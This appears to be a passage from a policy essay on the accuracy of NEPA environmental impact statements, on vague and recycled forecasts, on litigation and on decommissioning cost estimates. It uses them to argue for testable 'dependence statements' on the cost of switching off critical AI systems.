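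The individual cases explain the gap better than the totals do. The Army Corps of Engineers predicted that in warm months the reservoir behind its Paint Creek Dam in Ohio would form a surface layer 10 to 20 feet deep, with no oxygen in the water at the bottom. The Corps then measured temperature and oxygen about once a month, and the forecast was close. (It had nearly finished the dam by the time it filed the statement, so the forecast was good science that came too late to influence much.)

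The Department of Housing and Urban Development assessed a development of mostly high-rise and mid-rise flats on eight city blocks in St. Paul. It wrote that the school system "has sufficient capacity to handle additional students". Enrolment at the local school had fallen from almost 600 to about 300 in seven years. The statement would have been consistent with anything from a further fall in enrolment to a doubling, so the team could not call it wrong.

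The same department made a bolder forecast about a housing estate in Virginia next to a firing range used by a prison and a police academy. It wrote that "there is no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range." In April 1983 a few dozen stray bullets hit houses and yards on the estate. The forecast could be checked even though it contained no number, because it ruled out something that later happened.

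Peter Duinker, writing in the Environment Canada volume, argued that a forecast is better quantitative and wrong than qualitative and untestable. Culhane disagreed. He thought the school sentence was sensible because the city only needed to know whether there was room. He also held that Congress had wanted agencies to think and to face public scrutiny, not to supply auditors with tidy data. He has a point about the school. But in the invented dispatch example, the decision to keep the human dispatchers depends on whether reversal would cost more or less than about 43 million dollars, and a reader can't tell which from a sentence that calls the cost "manageable". Duinker's rule seems right for any quantity that a decision depends on, though a range or an upper limit will often be enough.

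Culhane found that forecasts about controversial impacts were the least accurate group, and that economic forecasts did worse than physical, biological or social ones. The economic gap was small compared with the spread of the scores, so it may not mean much. Both findings are still discouraging for dependence statements, because a reversal cost is an economic forecast and a high one is likely to be controversial.

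One of the economic forecasts failed even though the engineering went to plan. The Corps deepened a channel near Boston so that larger tankers could use it, and the shift to larger ships was the main benefit in its cost-benefit analysis. After the work, the number of deep-draught ships fell from between 30 and 50 a year to between 15 and 25. Their main customer, a power station, had closed. The Corps had assumed there would be demand for the larger ships that the channel allowed.

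### Why 79% is too generous

A British audit had more favorable results. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000) used site visits, interviews and documents to examine 865 predictions from 28 projects. It found that 488 of the predictions (56%) could be checked. Of those, 383 (79%) were accurate or nearly accurate, and 105 were inaccurate. Only six impacts occurred that nobody had predicted.

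The other 377 predictions, 44% of the total, could not be audited, mainly because of missing data, vague or ambiguous wording, or timing. The 79% therefore covers only the predictions that were specific enough to test and had data available. Of all 865 predictions the developers made, 383, or 44%, were confirmed as correct. If every untested prediction had also come true, the share would be 88%.

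The true figure is somewhere between those limits, but there is no good reason to put it at 79%, because predictions do not become untestable at random. A consultant who is unsure of a noise level has a reason to write that noise "may increase at times" instead of giving a figure in decibels. Effects that are easy to measure are also more likely to have data, and they are probably easier to predict. Even when a vague prediction turned out to be right, it was of little use to the official who had to decide.

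If a regulator published scores for dependence statements based on the share of each operator's tested forecasts that proved correct, an operator could improve its score by rewording its most doubtful forecasts so that nobody could test them. Counting untestable forecasts as failures would remove that incentive. Under that rule, the British projects would score 44%.

Ralf Buckley's 1991 audit of Australian statements measured how close the quantified, testable predictions came to the actual results. Even these predictions were often far off, with an average accuracy of 44%. (This figure measures closeness, so its match with the British figure is a coincidence.) Accuracy averaged 33% where the impact was more severe than predicted and 53% where it was not.

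### Mitigation taken on trust

An agency can also avoid a testable forecast by predicting serious harm and then promising to prevent it. *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) examined 68 statements from seven countries, most of them begun between 2012 and 2015. About a fifth of the statements rated impacts both before and after mitigation (measures to reduce the harm). Those statements proposed mitigation for 447 significant impacts and, after accounting for it, rated only 22 of them as still significant.

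That record is less impressive because nobody had shown that the measures work. Singh and colleagues found no statement that assessed both the effectiveness of its measures and the uncertainty about them, even for measures such as replacement fish habitat, which other research had found to fail in some cases. Typically between 5% and 11% of the measures came with wording such as "where feasible", which left open whether anybody would carry them out.

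Singh and colleagues consider a more charitable explanation for why the statements report so few significant impacts overall, that assessment may weed out the worst projects before anyone finishes a statement. That could well be part of the reason, but it does not explain why 425 impacts that the statements' writers had themselves called significant were no longer rated significant because of promises.

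The fallback in a dependence statement serves the same purpose as a mitigation measure in an environmental impact assessment. Shelby's "fictional" fallback, a manual process that exists only on paper, is an untested mitigation measure. For example, a hospital could write that losing its triage AI would seriously endanger patients, but that nurses would revert to the manual procedure and the remaining risk is therefore low. That conclusion depends entirely on whether the nurses can still carry out the procedure.

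The review also found statements that covered too short a period. Old mines can leak acid into rivers for decades or even centuries, but eight of the nine mining statements in the sample covered only the short term, and most stopped within four years of the mine's closure. An operator that gave the cost of reversal for only the first year of an AI would be leaving out later years in the same way.

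### Long documents and page limits

The forecasts were vague even though the statements had plenty of space for detail. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020), final statements averaged 661 pages, with a median of 447, and appendices averaged another 1,042. Federal rules had said since 1978 that the text should normally be under 150 pages, or under 300 for unusually complex proposals, but only 7% of the statements were 150 pages or shorter. That comparison is a little unfair because the page counts include material that the limit did not cover, such as summaries and lists of preparers. When the council excluded that material for 2018, 19% of statements met the 150-page limit and 51% were 300 pages or shorter.

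Congress turned the recommendation into law in 2023. Under the amended act, an agency should generally finish an impact statement within two years and keep it to between 150 and 300 pages, not counting citations and appendices (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The consultancy ICF, in *New amendments to NEPA in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023*, forecast that practitioners would use the exception for appendices to move the technical analysis there, leaving the main document as an extended executive summary. Some agencies evidently expected the same, since the law firm Van Ness Feldman reports that new agency procedures restrict what an appendix may contain.

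Zapatka and Landau (2026), in *NEPA by the Numbers*, found that the main documents for energy projects have become modestly shorter since the law changed, although 35% of the impact statements still ran to more than 300 pages. They did not count appendix pages, so ICF's forecast remains untested. They also did not examine whether the shorter statements were better or worse.

Agencies have also been preparing statements faster, but the trend began before the law. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) reports that the median time from the notice of intent to the final statement fell from 3.6 years for statements finished in 2019 to 2.2 years for those finished in 2024. In 2024, 41% took two years or less. The council considered it too early to credit the new deadline for the faster pace, because agencies had started many of these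 statements before the deadline existed.

Agencies must now tell Congress which deadlines they miss. For its *2025 Report to Congress on Missed Deadlines* (2025), the Council on Environmental Quality asked 14 departments and 40 independent agencies about the law's first two years. The report lists a shorter environmental assessment for a military cyber facility at Fort Meade. Three of the parties had signed the finding of no significant impact by December 2024, a month before the deadline, but the garrison commander's signature was then delayed for months in a legal office. A deadline on analysis does little to prevent delays in signing.

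A page limit is an equally crude way to reduce boilerplate. A writer who has to cut 200 pages can remove either the standard paragraphs about soil or the tables needed to check the forecasts, and a writer who fears being proved wrong would rather remove the tables. Requiring a minimum number of testable forecasts in a dependence statement would probably do more good than limiting its length.

### Recycled text

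Reused text and untestable text overlap only partly. Ulibarri, Marantz and Scott (2019), in *Use of Boilerplate Language in Regulatory Documents*, use "boilerplate" for standard blocks of text that writers repeat with minor changes. They say it contributes to the growing length of regulatory documents but can also free staff for other work. A standard paragraph with one checkable number can be more useful than a page of original prose without any.

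*Recycled text and risk communication in natural gas pipeline environmental impact assessments* (2021) tested whether the wording of assessments varies with the risk. Hileman, Angst and colleagues measured how many miles of 46 of the largest American gas pipelines approved between 1997 and 2019 crossed ground with a high risk of landslides. Half of the pipelines crossed none, and the highest figure was about 225 miles. The researchers then compared the assessments' passages about landslides.

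Their method gives each word in a document a weight,

$$w = f \times \ln\left(\frac{N}{n}\right)$$

where $f$ is how often the word occurs in that document, $N$ is the number of documents and $n$ is the number that contain the word. A word that appears everywhere gets a weight of zero, and a word that is common in one document but rare elsewhere gets a high one. Comparing two documents' weights yields a similarity score between 0 and 1.

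If the writers had tailored their text to the danger, the assessments of any two pipelines should have been about as similar as the pipelines' risks, but the match was loose. Assessments of riskier pipelines contained more sentences about landslides. But some pairs of pipelines with very different risks had closely matching text, in which the writers had changed little except place names and figures. These pairs tended to come from the same region and the same few years, which suggests that writers were working from a recent document on a similar project.

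Hileman and colleagues do not consider this dishonest, and the figures may have been correct. They worry that if residents read the same reassuring paragraph about 2 miles of unstable ground and about 200, they will not know which number should alarm them. The worry is reasonable, because landslides do damage pipelines. One of the 46, the Leach XPress, ruptured and exploded after earth movement in West Virginia within six months of opening in 2018. Even so, only 7% of all pairs had text more similar than the researchers expected from the pipelines' location, their risk and the amount of text.

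A larger study is more reassuring. Scott, Marantz and Ulibarri (2022), in *Use of Boilerplate Language in Regulatory Documents*, looked for repeated passages in 1,015 impact statements from 22 agencies. They found reuse mainly where there was a good reason for it or where statements shared authors or consulting firms, and concluded that agencies mostly do not treat the statements as a mere formality. This is good evidence that agencies do not simply copy old statements, but it is weaker evidence about vagueness, since an original sentence can still be untestable.

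### What AI does to the price of boilerplate

Until recently, someone had to spend time writing the padding in a statement. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, now runs a project called PermitAI, which aims to speed up federal permitting with AI. According to Zapatka and Landau, the project has released more than 120,000 NEPA documents from about 60,000 reviews in machine-readable form. A language model with access to such a collection could draft a plausible section on landslides in seconds, including the usual qualifications.

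Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the forecasts in AI-drafted and human-written statements, so the effect of AI drafting on their quality is unknown. It will probably make statements less expensive to produce, and when text costs almost nothing, a long statement no longer shows that anyone has thought about the project. Easier drafting would also weaken a useful side effect that Karkkainen described, in which agencies reduce a project's harm to avoid the work of a full statement.

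The same tools make boilerplate easier to find. Culhane's team recorded twelve characteristics of each of its 1,105 forecasts by hand, more than 13,000 entries. A language model could probably do a first pass over every dependence statement in a country, marking the sentences that no outcome could contradict and the paragraphs that appear in fifty other statements. But an operator could run the same check before filing and have its own model add figures until every sentence passed. Automated review is therefore only a partial answer, because nobody can tell a made-up number from a measured one without comparing it with an outcome.

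### Who writes, and who checks afterwards

The people who write the statements have good reason to keep their forecasts vague. In many countries the developer writes the statement or pays for it, and a consultant can avoid being proved wrong in public by predicting that a dam's design "will facilitate fish passage" rather than that 80% of the salmon will get past it. According to the British Ecological Society's *Environmental impact assessments around the world do not meet scientific standards*, a summary of the review by Singh and colleagues, the consultants writing the report overwhelmingly decided which impacts were important and did not clearly explain why. Fear of lawsuits also encourages agencies to reuse wording that lawyers have already approved.

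The 2023 amendments bring the American system closer to this arrangement. Agencies must set up procedures that let a project's sponsor prepare the documents under supervision, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *Amendments to the National Environmental Policy Act* (2023). The agency must still evaluate the documents independently and take responsibility for them. Ascher (2005), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, recommends balancing the funding, analysis and review of forecasts between different interests, so that no single party controls all three. This would be hard to do for AI, because the operator and its supplier hold most of the information about the system. A regulator could more easily let them write the statement and have someone else check it.

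NEPA does not require anyone to check forecasts afterwards, so consultants who forecast badly look the same as those who forecast well, and both get little feedback to learn from.

The evidence that compulsory monitoring would fix this is encouraging but thin. Culhane found that agencies generally kept their promises about mitigation. Those forecasts were more accurate than the rest, and among the secondary ratings he recorded fifteen measures as done and one as not done. His best example is from the same channel near Boston where the larger tankers never arrived. The Corps had to blast rock close to oil storage tanks. It promised that vibration at the nearest building onshore, a house, would stay at or below 0.5 inches per second, and it hired a contractor to measure every blast. Over 36 days of blasting, only three readings exceeded 0.23. The highest was 0.53, about the same as the 0.52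 the contractor recorded when a small child jumped on the house's carpeted floor.

The Corps had specified a limit and a place, and somebody measured the result. But the project was dangerous and the neighbours were watching, so the Corps might have been just as careful without the promise. None of these audits compared similar projects with and without a duty to monitor, which would be a proper test.

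Monitoring also fails when the forecast is too vague to compare with the data. In St. Paul, the auditors had yearly enrolment figures for the local school and the whole city, but they still could not test the sentence about capacity. Monitoring plans can also be boilerplate. Many of the plans that Singh and colleagues read amounted to a statement that the developer intended to write one eventually.

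Forecasts of shutdown cost are also harder to check than forecasts of road noise. Noise can be measured once the road opens, but the cost of switching off an AI arises only if somebody switches it off, which may never happen, or may first happen in an emergency. Ordinary monitoring would therefore leave the most important forecast in a dependence statement untested for years. To check it, the operator has to produce the outcome deliberately in a reversal test, and the statement has to include a forecast of the test's result.

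### Two sentences about an ambulance service

Suppose the invented ambulance service writes this in its dependence statement:

"In the event that the dispatch AI becomes unavailable, the service will maintain appropriate manual procedures to minimise disruption as far as practicable."

No outcome could contradict the sentence. Even if callers wait an hour for an ambulance, the service can reply that a shorter wait was not practicable. Any hospital, bank or power company could use the same sentence with two words changed.

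It could instead write this:

"If the service switches off the dispatch AI without notice on a Friday evening in March 2029, the staff on shift will assign an ambulance within three minutes to at least 90% of life-threatening calls over the next four hours. We put the chance of missing this target at one in ten."

The March sentence can be tested because it gives the event, the date, the measurement and the result that would count as failure. An inspector with a stopwatch and the call log could check it in one evening. In a live service, the inspector would need the AI ready to take over again if callers were at risk, and having to use it would count as a failure. "Reversal would cost about $70 million" also contains a number, but nobody could check it without knowing the year, what the service would revert to and which losses the figure includes.

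One missed target would not prove the stated odds wrong, since the service had allowed for a one-in-ten chance of failure. But if forty services gave the same odds and twenty missed, a regulator would know that the industry was overestimating its fallbacks, and by roughly how much.

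## How much litigation did impact statements invite, and what did it do?

A vague forecast has no consequences for its writer unless somebody can challenge it effectively. Under NEPA, the challenger has usually been a private group that sues the agency. Congress did not plan this, and Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, report that nobody in the debates before the act passed mentioned court review of the statements. Federal judges began that review in 1971, in a case about the Atomic Energy Commission's rules. They held that they would check closely whether agencies had followed the procedure but leave the final choice to the agencies. By March 1973 opponents had filed 363 suits, and judges had issued 51 injunctions (orders that halt a project).

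### One in 450, or more than one in four

The argument about how much litigation followed centers on two figures. Ruple and Race (2020), in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, counted 1,499 suits between 2001 and 2013, about 115 a year. With roughly 51,000 NEPA decisions a year, that came to one suit for every 450 decisions, and they concluded that critics may overstate the burden. Bennon and Wilson examined 355 large energy and transport projects whose final impact statements appeared between 2010 and 2018. Opponents challenged 100 of them (28%) in court, including 64% of the solar projects.

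Both figures can be right because they have different denominators. About 95% of the decisions in the first count are categorical exclusions from the process, nearly 5% are short environmental assessments, and fewer than 1% are full statements. The total is also rough, because no agency counts all the exclusions. Another estimate that Ruple and Race cite is nearly three times as high, which would put the rate of lawsuits below one in 1,000.

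Most of the gap disappears when only full statements are counted. Adelman and Glicksman, in *Presidential and Judicial Politics in Environmental Litigation*, estimate that opponents challenge about 20% of full statements. In Ruple and Race's own data, courts ruled on the adequacy of 16% of full statements.

| What the count covers | Share |
|---|---|
| Suits per NEPA decision of any kind (Ruple and Race) | 0.22% |
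| Court rulings on adequacy per final statement (Ruple and Race) | 16% |
| Full statements that opponents challenge (Adelman and Glicksman) | 20% |
| Large energy and transport projects with a NEPA suit (Bennon and Wilson) | 25% |
| The same projects with a suit under any law (Bennon and Wilson) | 28% |

The solar figure is less reliable because it is based on only 22 projects. Resources for the Future (2025), a research institute, found that nearly a third of solar projects with full statements and half of wind projects faced court challenges. Bennon and Wilson's figure for wind was 38%. These samples are too small to support a ranking of the industries.

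Mance (2025), in *The Real Story of NEPA Litigation in Clean Energy Permitting*, concludes that clean energy plays at most a minimal part in NEPA litigation. This appears to conflict with Bennon and Wilson's findings because the denominators again differ. Opponents sued over 14 of Bennon and Wilson's 22 solar projects, but plaintiffs were filing around 100 NEPA suits a year at the time, so those 14 projects would account for less than 2% of all suits over eight years. Solar developers therefore have reason to worry about lawsuits even though solar cases are a small share of NEPA litigation.

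The right comparison for AI depends on how many systems the rule covers. If hospitals had to file a statement for every AI tool, including one that drafts letters, most filings would attract no interest and the rate of suits might well be close to one in 450. A rule limited to critical systems would cover the deployments people have most reason to challenge. Its statements would resemble full impact statements, and if the law lets people sue as freely as NEPA does, a government should plan for a rate closer to one in five.

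Lawsuits depend on more than importance. Adelman and Glicksman found that the Federal Highway Administration wrote about 8% of full statements but faced 2% of the suits over them, while the Forest Service wrote 22% and faced 31%. Forests have organised defenders who have been suing for decades, but no equivalent groups exist yet for dispatch software. Nurses' unions or patients' groups could take on that role, though probably not in the first few years.

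### Who sues, who wins and how long it takes

Environmental groups filed about 70% of the district court cases in Adelman and Glicksman's sample, which covers 2001 to 2015. Local groups filed roughly twice as many as national ones, and businesses filed 7%. Environmental groups won 35% of their cases in district court, compared with 16% for other plaintiffs.

The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants to change NEPA, later compiled more than 1,400 cases. In *The Procedural Hangover*, it reports that advocacy groups took part in 75% of the judgments, and that 26% of rulings found a legal flaw and ordered the agency to fix it.

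People draw opposite conclusions from similar numbers. Adelman and Glicksman point out that environmental groups win more often than other plaintiffs, and reason that groups suing only to cause delay would win less often. The Breakthrough Institute treats the low success rate as a sign that many suits are frivolous. In Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact*, Eric Biber objects that a win rate cannot show whether the suits have merit, because the parties choose which cases to file and which to settle. If agencies settle the cases they expect to lose, plaintiffs will lose most of the rest even when their complaints are generally sound. Biber is right, and his objection also undercuts Adelman and Glicksman's defence of the plaintiffs. Agencies win around 70% of challenges to their decisions across all areas of law, so NEPA plaintiffs do about as well as other plaintiffs who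 sue agencies.

Results also depended on who was president. Environmental groups won 45% of their district court cases under George W. Bush and 24% under Barack Obama. In the Bush years, judges appointed by Democrats ruled for plaintiffs 48% of the time, compared with 31% for judges appointed by Republicans. The difference was smaller under Obama and not statistically significant. Adelman and Glicksman think agencies complied less carefully under Bush. If so, lawsuits contributed most to enforcement when the government had the least interest in enforcing its own duty. But litigation is a poor way to enforce a standard when an agency's chances also depend on which judge hears the case.

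The median case in Adelman and Glicksman's sample took 23 months, and three quarters ended within 39 months, though those figures cover only the Bush years. In the Breakthrough Institute's larger collection, the median was 19 months, and 7% of projects were in court for more than six years.

A 2025 memo from the House Natural Resources Committee gives a longer figure, an average of 4.2 years to resolve litigation over an impact statement. The figure comes from Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, an earlier report on 387 appeals between 2013 and 2022. The report found that agencies won about 80% of the appeals and that an average of 4.2 years passed between the publication of a review and the end of the appeal. The memo overstates the delay, because the 4.2 years include the time before anyone sued and the sample leaves out every case that ended in district court.

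Biber had criticised the earlier report on the second point in *Collecting useful data on NEPA*, on Legal Planet. He added that it could not show a rising rate of litigation without data on how many projects opponents might have challenged. The later report adds district court decisions, but only those in the legal database Westlaw, which misses many suits that end without a decision. Those suits are probably shorter, so even 19 months may overstate how long a typical case lasts.

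### Enforcement or delay

The Breakthrough Institute's leading example of harm is the Smokey Project, a Forest Service plan to thin and burn about 7,000 acres of California forest to reduce wildfire damage. An environmental group sued in September 2013 to protect the northern spotted owl. In February 2017 a judge ruled that the service had not looked hard enough at the owl's habitat or at alternatives, and halted the project. The service supplied more information, the judge lifted the order in March 2018, and an appeals court sided with the service in June 2019. In 2020, before the work had properly begun, the largest fire in California's history burned the whole area.

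The case supports both sides. The suit took almost six years, and the fire probably harmed the owls more than the thinning would have. But the judge found the analysis inadequate, so the complaint was not frivolous. The order halting the project lasted only about 13 months and ended more than two years before the fire. The Forest Service may have waited for the appeal, but the lawsuit still does not explain a year of the delay.

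More systematic studies also link lawsuits to delays and cancellations. Resources for the Future found that court challenges caused or contributed to the end of three wind and solar projects and significantly delayed six more, although the courts usually sided with the government. Bennon and Wilson found that projects facing lawsuits were more likely to be canceled. The lawsuits may not explain all of that difference, since weak or unpopular projects attract lawsuits and may fail without them.

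The argument for the suits is that NEPA has no other strong means of enforcement, since no inspector fines an agency for a bad statement. Without the threat of a suit, more agencies might skip the analysis, as Ackerman recalls Forest Service managers doing. The suits also exposed real defects. Ruple and Race report that judges found 42% of the full statements they ruled on between 2005 and 2013 to be inadequate. Those statements were about 7% of all the final statements agencies produced.

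Those figures show that suits made agencies redo deficient work, with a typical delay of one and a half to two years. They don't show whether the second attempt led to a better project. Counts of lawsuits also miss the projects that agencies improved or abandoned for fear of being sued. Biber makes this point against the Breakthrough Institute, but it applies to every count of cases.

### Writing for the judge

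Agencies also change what they write for fear of being sued, a practice Bennon and Wilson describe as "litigation-proofing". Judges usually defer to an agency's conclusions on matters it has studied, but are much stricter about an impact or alternative that it left out. Opponents therefore use the comment period to name things the agency has not studied. The agency's safest reply is to study them all, because adding a chapter helps it in court far more than making a forecast more precise.

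The growth in length fits this account. In the summer of 1971, state highway departments drafted 423 impact statements, most of them under 15 pages and only six over 85. By the 2010s, the average final statement was 661 pages long. Science and other laws also became more demanding over those decades, so litigation cannot be the only cause. Early research on the Army Corps of Engineers, cited by Bennon and Wilson, provides more direct evidence. The Corps put more than twice as much effort into statements for controversial projects as into others, and districts that opponents had already sued put in more effort than average. In a 2010 survey, Forest Service officials often ranked the likelihood of litigation above the likely environmental impact when deciding whether a project needed a full statement.

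Ruple and Race compared eight agencies and found that those that spent more time on their statements tended to face fewer suits. With only eight agencies, a pattern at least this strong would turn up by chance about one time in five. The Federal Highway Administration took a median of 6.9 years and faced about a third as many suits as its share of statements would predict. The Forest Service took 2.9 years and faced 40% more than predicted. But the Fish and Wildlife Service was slower than average and had the highest rate of suits.

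Bennon and Wilson found a similar pattern across industries. New highways took an average of 9.6 years to get through the process and 26% of the projects drew lawsuits, compared with 2.4 years and 64% for solar projects. They offer another explanation for the pattern. Solar developers have their own money at risk, so they may prefer a quick statement and a possible lawsuit to years of revision, while public road agencies can take the time to keep revising.

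Even if the extra 7.2 years of preparation were the whole reason for the difference, they would prevent 38 suits for every 100 projects. At 23 months per suit, that saves an average of about nine months per project, far less than the time added. Ruple and Race's finding is a reasonable warning against very tight deadlines, but it does not justify slow preparation as a way to save time.

### The railway in the Uinta Basin

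In 2025, the Supreme Court tried to end this contest over missing topics. A group of Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to connect the Uinta Basin to the national rail network, so that crude oil could reach Gulf Coast refineries. The Surface Transportation Board, which must approve new railways, held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and produced a 3,600-page impact statement.

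Eagle County, Colorado, and several environmental groups sued anyway. They argued that trains two miles long could spill oil into the Colorado River, and that refining another 5 billion gallons of crude a year could speed up global warming, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). The federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the Board's analysis was too narrow. It wanted more analysis of the oil wells that the railway would encourage "upstream" and the refining that would follow "downstream".

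In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), all eight participating U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to reverse that decision. In his opinion, Justice Brett Kavanaugh told judges to give agencies substantial deference in NEPA cases, including on a statement's scope and level of detail. The opinion also held that NEPA did not require the Board to study the effects of upstream and downstream projects that were separate in time or place from the railway. Kavanaugh added that a gap in a statement does not necessarily justify cancelling an approval unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused the project had it filled the gap.

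Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by two other justices, reached the same result on narrower grounds. She reasoned that the Board had no legal authority to reject a railway based on what other people would do with the oil, so it did not have to study those effects.

The ruling should make litigation-proofing less necessary, since an agency no longer has to answer every suggestion with a new chapter. It also makes a thin statement easier to defend. The ruling's treatment of separate projects would matter a great deal for AI. Suppose a bank installs an AI to clear payments, and a payroll company later builds a service on top of it. Under a similar rule, the bank could leave the payroll company out of its dependence statement because that company's decision was separate and came later. With each operator reporting only its own part, much of the cost of a shutdown could be missed.

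### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Court ruled shortly after the White House withdrew the government-wide NEPA regulations. The repeal took effect through an interim rule in April 2025 and became final in January 2026. In November 2024, a panel of the appeals court in Washington had already said that the Council on Environmental Quality never had the power to issue binding rules.

The repeal removes requirements that judges had interpreted for more than four decades. Plaintiffs now have to argue from the brief text of the act and from procedures that each agency can rewrite. Where an agency no longer publishes a draft, opponents also lose their best chance to point out a missing alternative before the decision. The new procedures could still produce more suits at first, because nobody yet knows how judges will read them.

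The early results show no dramatic change. The lawyers Hernandez and Wagner counted 32 substantive NEPA decisions from the federal appeals courts in 2025. Agencies won 22 outright and lost three, and most of the others were mixed. Agencies had also won about 80% of appeals in the decade before 2023, and some of the 2025 decisions came before the Supreme Court's ruling, so one year's total is weak evidence of the ruling's effect.

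Congress has mostly tried to make reviews faster. Its 2023 amendments let a project's sponsor sue over a missed deadline, so agencies can now be sued for moving too slowly as well as too hastily. Since July 2025, a sponsor can also pay 125% of a review's expected cost to get a one-year deadline for a full statement. The bill that the Senate passed in November 2026 would also change court challenges.

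Reformers have long proposed giving opponents less time to sue, but the Breakthrough Institute's data suggest that this would block few cases. The law generally allows six years, and the first challenge to a project typically arrives within six months of its approval. A shorter limit would mainly help developers whose projects nobody challenges, because their lenders could stop worrying about lawsuits sooner.

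Nearly all the litigation figures in this section come from the stricter system in place before these changes. A country that copied the American procedure as it stands in late 2026 should expect judges to intervene less often than they did under that system.

### Suing over a dependence statement

NEPA suits rely on a general law that lets people challenge the final decisions of federal agencies. If a veterans' hospital or the army had to publish a dependence statement before installing an AI, opponents could probably use the same law. A private hospital's or bank's decision to install an AI is not a government decision, so opponents would need a new right to sue unless a regulator had to approve the deployment. A statute that did not address lawsuits would repeat the gamble Congress took in 1969, when it left judges to work out how to enforce NEPA's requirements.

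A plaintiff would also have to show a personal stake. Agencies often contest this in NEPA cases, but the issue decided only about 6% of the cases in Adelman and Glicksman's district court sample. A hiker can say that a road will spoil a forest she visits, but a patient would have to argue that the hospital may one day switch off its AI, that the fallback will then fail, and that she will be there when it happens. A company that relies on the service every day might have a better claim.

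Military systems would be the hardest to challenge in court. Adelman and Glicksman suggest that the Defense Department faces few NEPA suits partly because plaintiffs doubt that judges will halt activities linked to national security. In 2008, the Supreme Court refused to stop naval training exercises. A statement about the Pentagon's reliance on Claude in the Maven system might also have been classified, which would have prevented outsiders from reading or challenging it.

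The usual court remedies work badly for AI that is already in use. A court can cancel the agency's decision or issue an injunction, according to NAEP, an association of environmental professionals. Halting a railway before construction causes delay and expense but leaves the land as it was. Ordering a hospital to switch off an AI it depends on would cause the harm that the statement was supposed to describe. The operators that depend most on their AI would therefore have the strongest argument against such an order, however poor their statements were.

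A judge could avoid this by protecting the fallback instead. In the invented ambulance example, the court could let the AI run but forbid the service from dismissing its dispatchers until it corrected its statement. The order would have to come early, because an ordinary suit takes more than a year and a half and the dispatchers would have found other jobs by then. But plaintiffs in NEPA cases rarely get temporary orders. Ruple and Race counted 128 suits with such an order in 13 years, about one for every twelve filed.

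The law should also set requirements that judges can check. If judges reviewed dependence statements as they have reviewed impact statements, looking for missing topics and deferring on the rest, operators would list every conceivable dependence without attaching a figure to any. A court has no good way to decide whether bringing back human dispatchers would cost 70 million dollars or 40 million, but it could quickly check whether the service published a figure for a stated year and ran the reversal test it had promised.

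If nobody could sue, a regulator would need the power to reject a bad statement and delay the deployment until the operator fixed it. The regulator could act before the dispatchers left, without waiting for an injured plaintiff. But it would have to be willing to confront the operator, which is least likely when both answer to the same minister. It would therefore be worth letting some outsider sue public hospitals and armies, even if the law barred suits against all other operators.

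## How good are advance estimates of the cost of undoing something?

A court could order an operator to publish its reversal cost, but that would achieve little if nobody can estimate the cost years ahead. Impact statements provide almost no evidence on whether anyone can, because the lists of irreversible commitments described earlier give no price for undoing anything. Nuclear plants, oil wells and large banks provide more evidence, because the law requires their owners to prepare for their end. Owners of plants and wells must also put up money for it.

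### Dismantling a reactor

Before an American nuclear plant starts up, its owner must arrange a trust fund or a guarantee to pay for decommissioning, which means dismantling the plant and cleaning up the site. The owner then reports on the fund every two years, according to NRC OIG, the inspector general of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The owner calculates the minimum needed with an NRC formula, or uses its own estimate for the site if that is higher.

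The NRC issued the formula on 27 July 1988, basing it on two studies from 1976 to 1980, when no large American plant had finished decommissioning. Two days later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Regulation* (1988) that the NRC's estimates were low and left out the cost of shipping spent fuel and demolishing non-radioactive buildings.

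Owners still face a gap of this kind. *Nuclear Decommissioning Trusts*, a study by the consultancy Callan, puts owners' estimates for 2020 at more than $85 billion, compared with $44 billion from the NRC's formula. It attributes most of the difference to managing spent fuel and restoring the sites. The NRC deliberately excludes these costs because it counts only the work needed to end a plant's licence, but somebody still has to pay them. A hospital could similarly report the cost of uninstalling its AI and leave out the cost of rehiring nurses.

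Short, Bierschbach and colleagues (2012), in *Assessment of the Adequacy of the 10 CFR 50.75(c) Minimum Decommissioning Fund*, compared older estimates with the costs at plants that had finished decommissioning. One estimate, from studies in the mid-1990s, was $271 million in 2010 prices for a typical pressurised water reactor. Four real plants of that type all cost more to decommission.

| Plant | Reported cost (2010 dollars) | Above the $271 million estimate by |
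|---|---|---|
| Trojan | $324 million | 19% |
| Rancho Seco | $512 million | 89% |
| Maine Yankee | $575 million | 112% |
| Haddam Neck | $919 million | 239% |

The average is $582 million, more than twice the estimate. With an error of that size, the hypothetical ambulance service would estimate its reversal cost at about $33 million when the true cost is $70 million. Keeping the dispatchers makes financial sense only if reversal would cost at least $43 million, so the service would wrongly conclude that it shouldn't keep them.

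The comparison is a little harsh, because the $271 million was not a forecast for these particular plants. Owners who estimated the cost for their own sites, with the same type of reactor, arrived at $458 million to $746 million. Two of the four finished plants had costs within that range, while Trojan's was well below it and Haddam Neck's well above. The check is rough because the two groups of plants differ, but it suggests that the range of site-specific estimates was in about the right place but too narrow. Haddam Neck had contaminated soil and very strict clean-up standards. Trojan's contractors removed the reactor vessel in one piece, and burying its waste was cheap.

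The formula also set some costs too low and others too high. Short and colleagues concluded that its allowances for project management, equipment removal and insurance had to rise by 100% to 250%, while its unit cost for waste disposal had to fall by 50% to 75%. These errors can cancel out, so the total looks reasonable until prices change. In February 2025 the NRC updated the formula's prices. Two of the country's four disposal sites had become moderately cheaper, so the minimum that owners must hold will probably fall on average, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Hikes Price Tag on Nuclear Plant Waste Burial Cleanup Funds*. If the other allowances are still too low, the update moves the minimum further from what owners will need.

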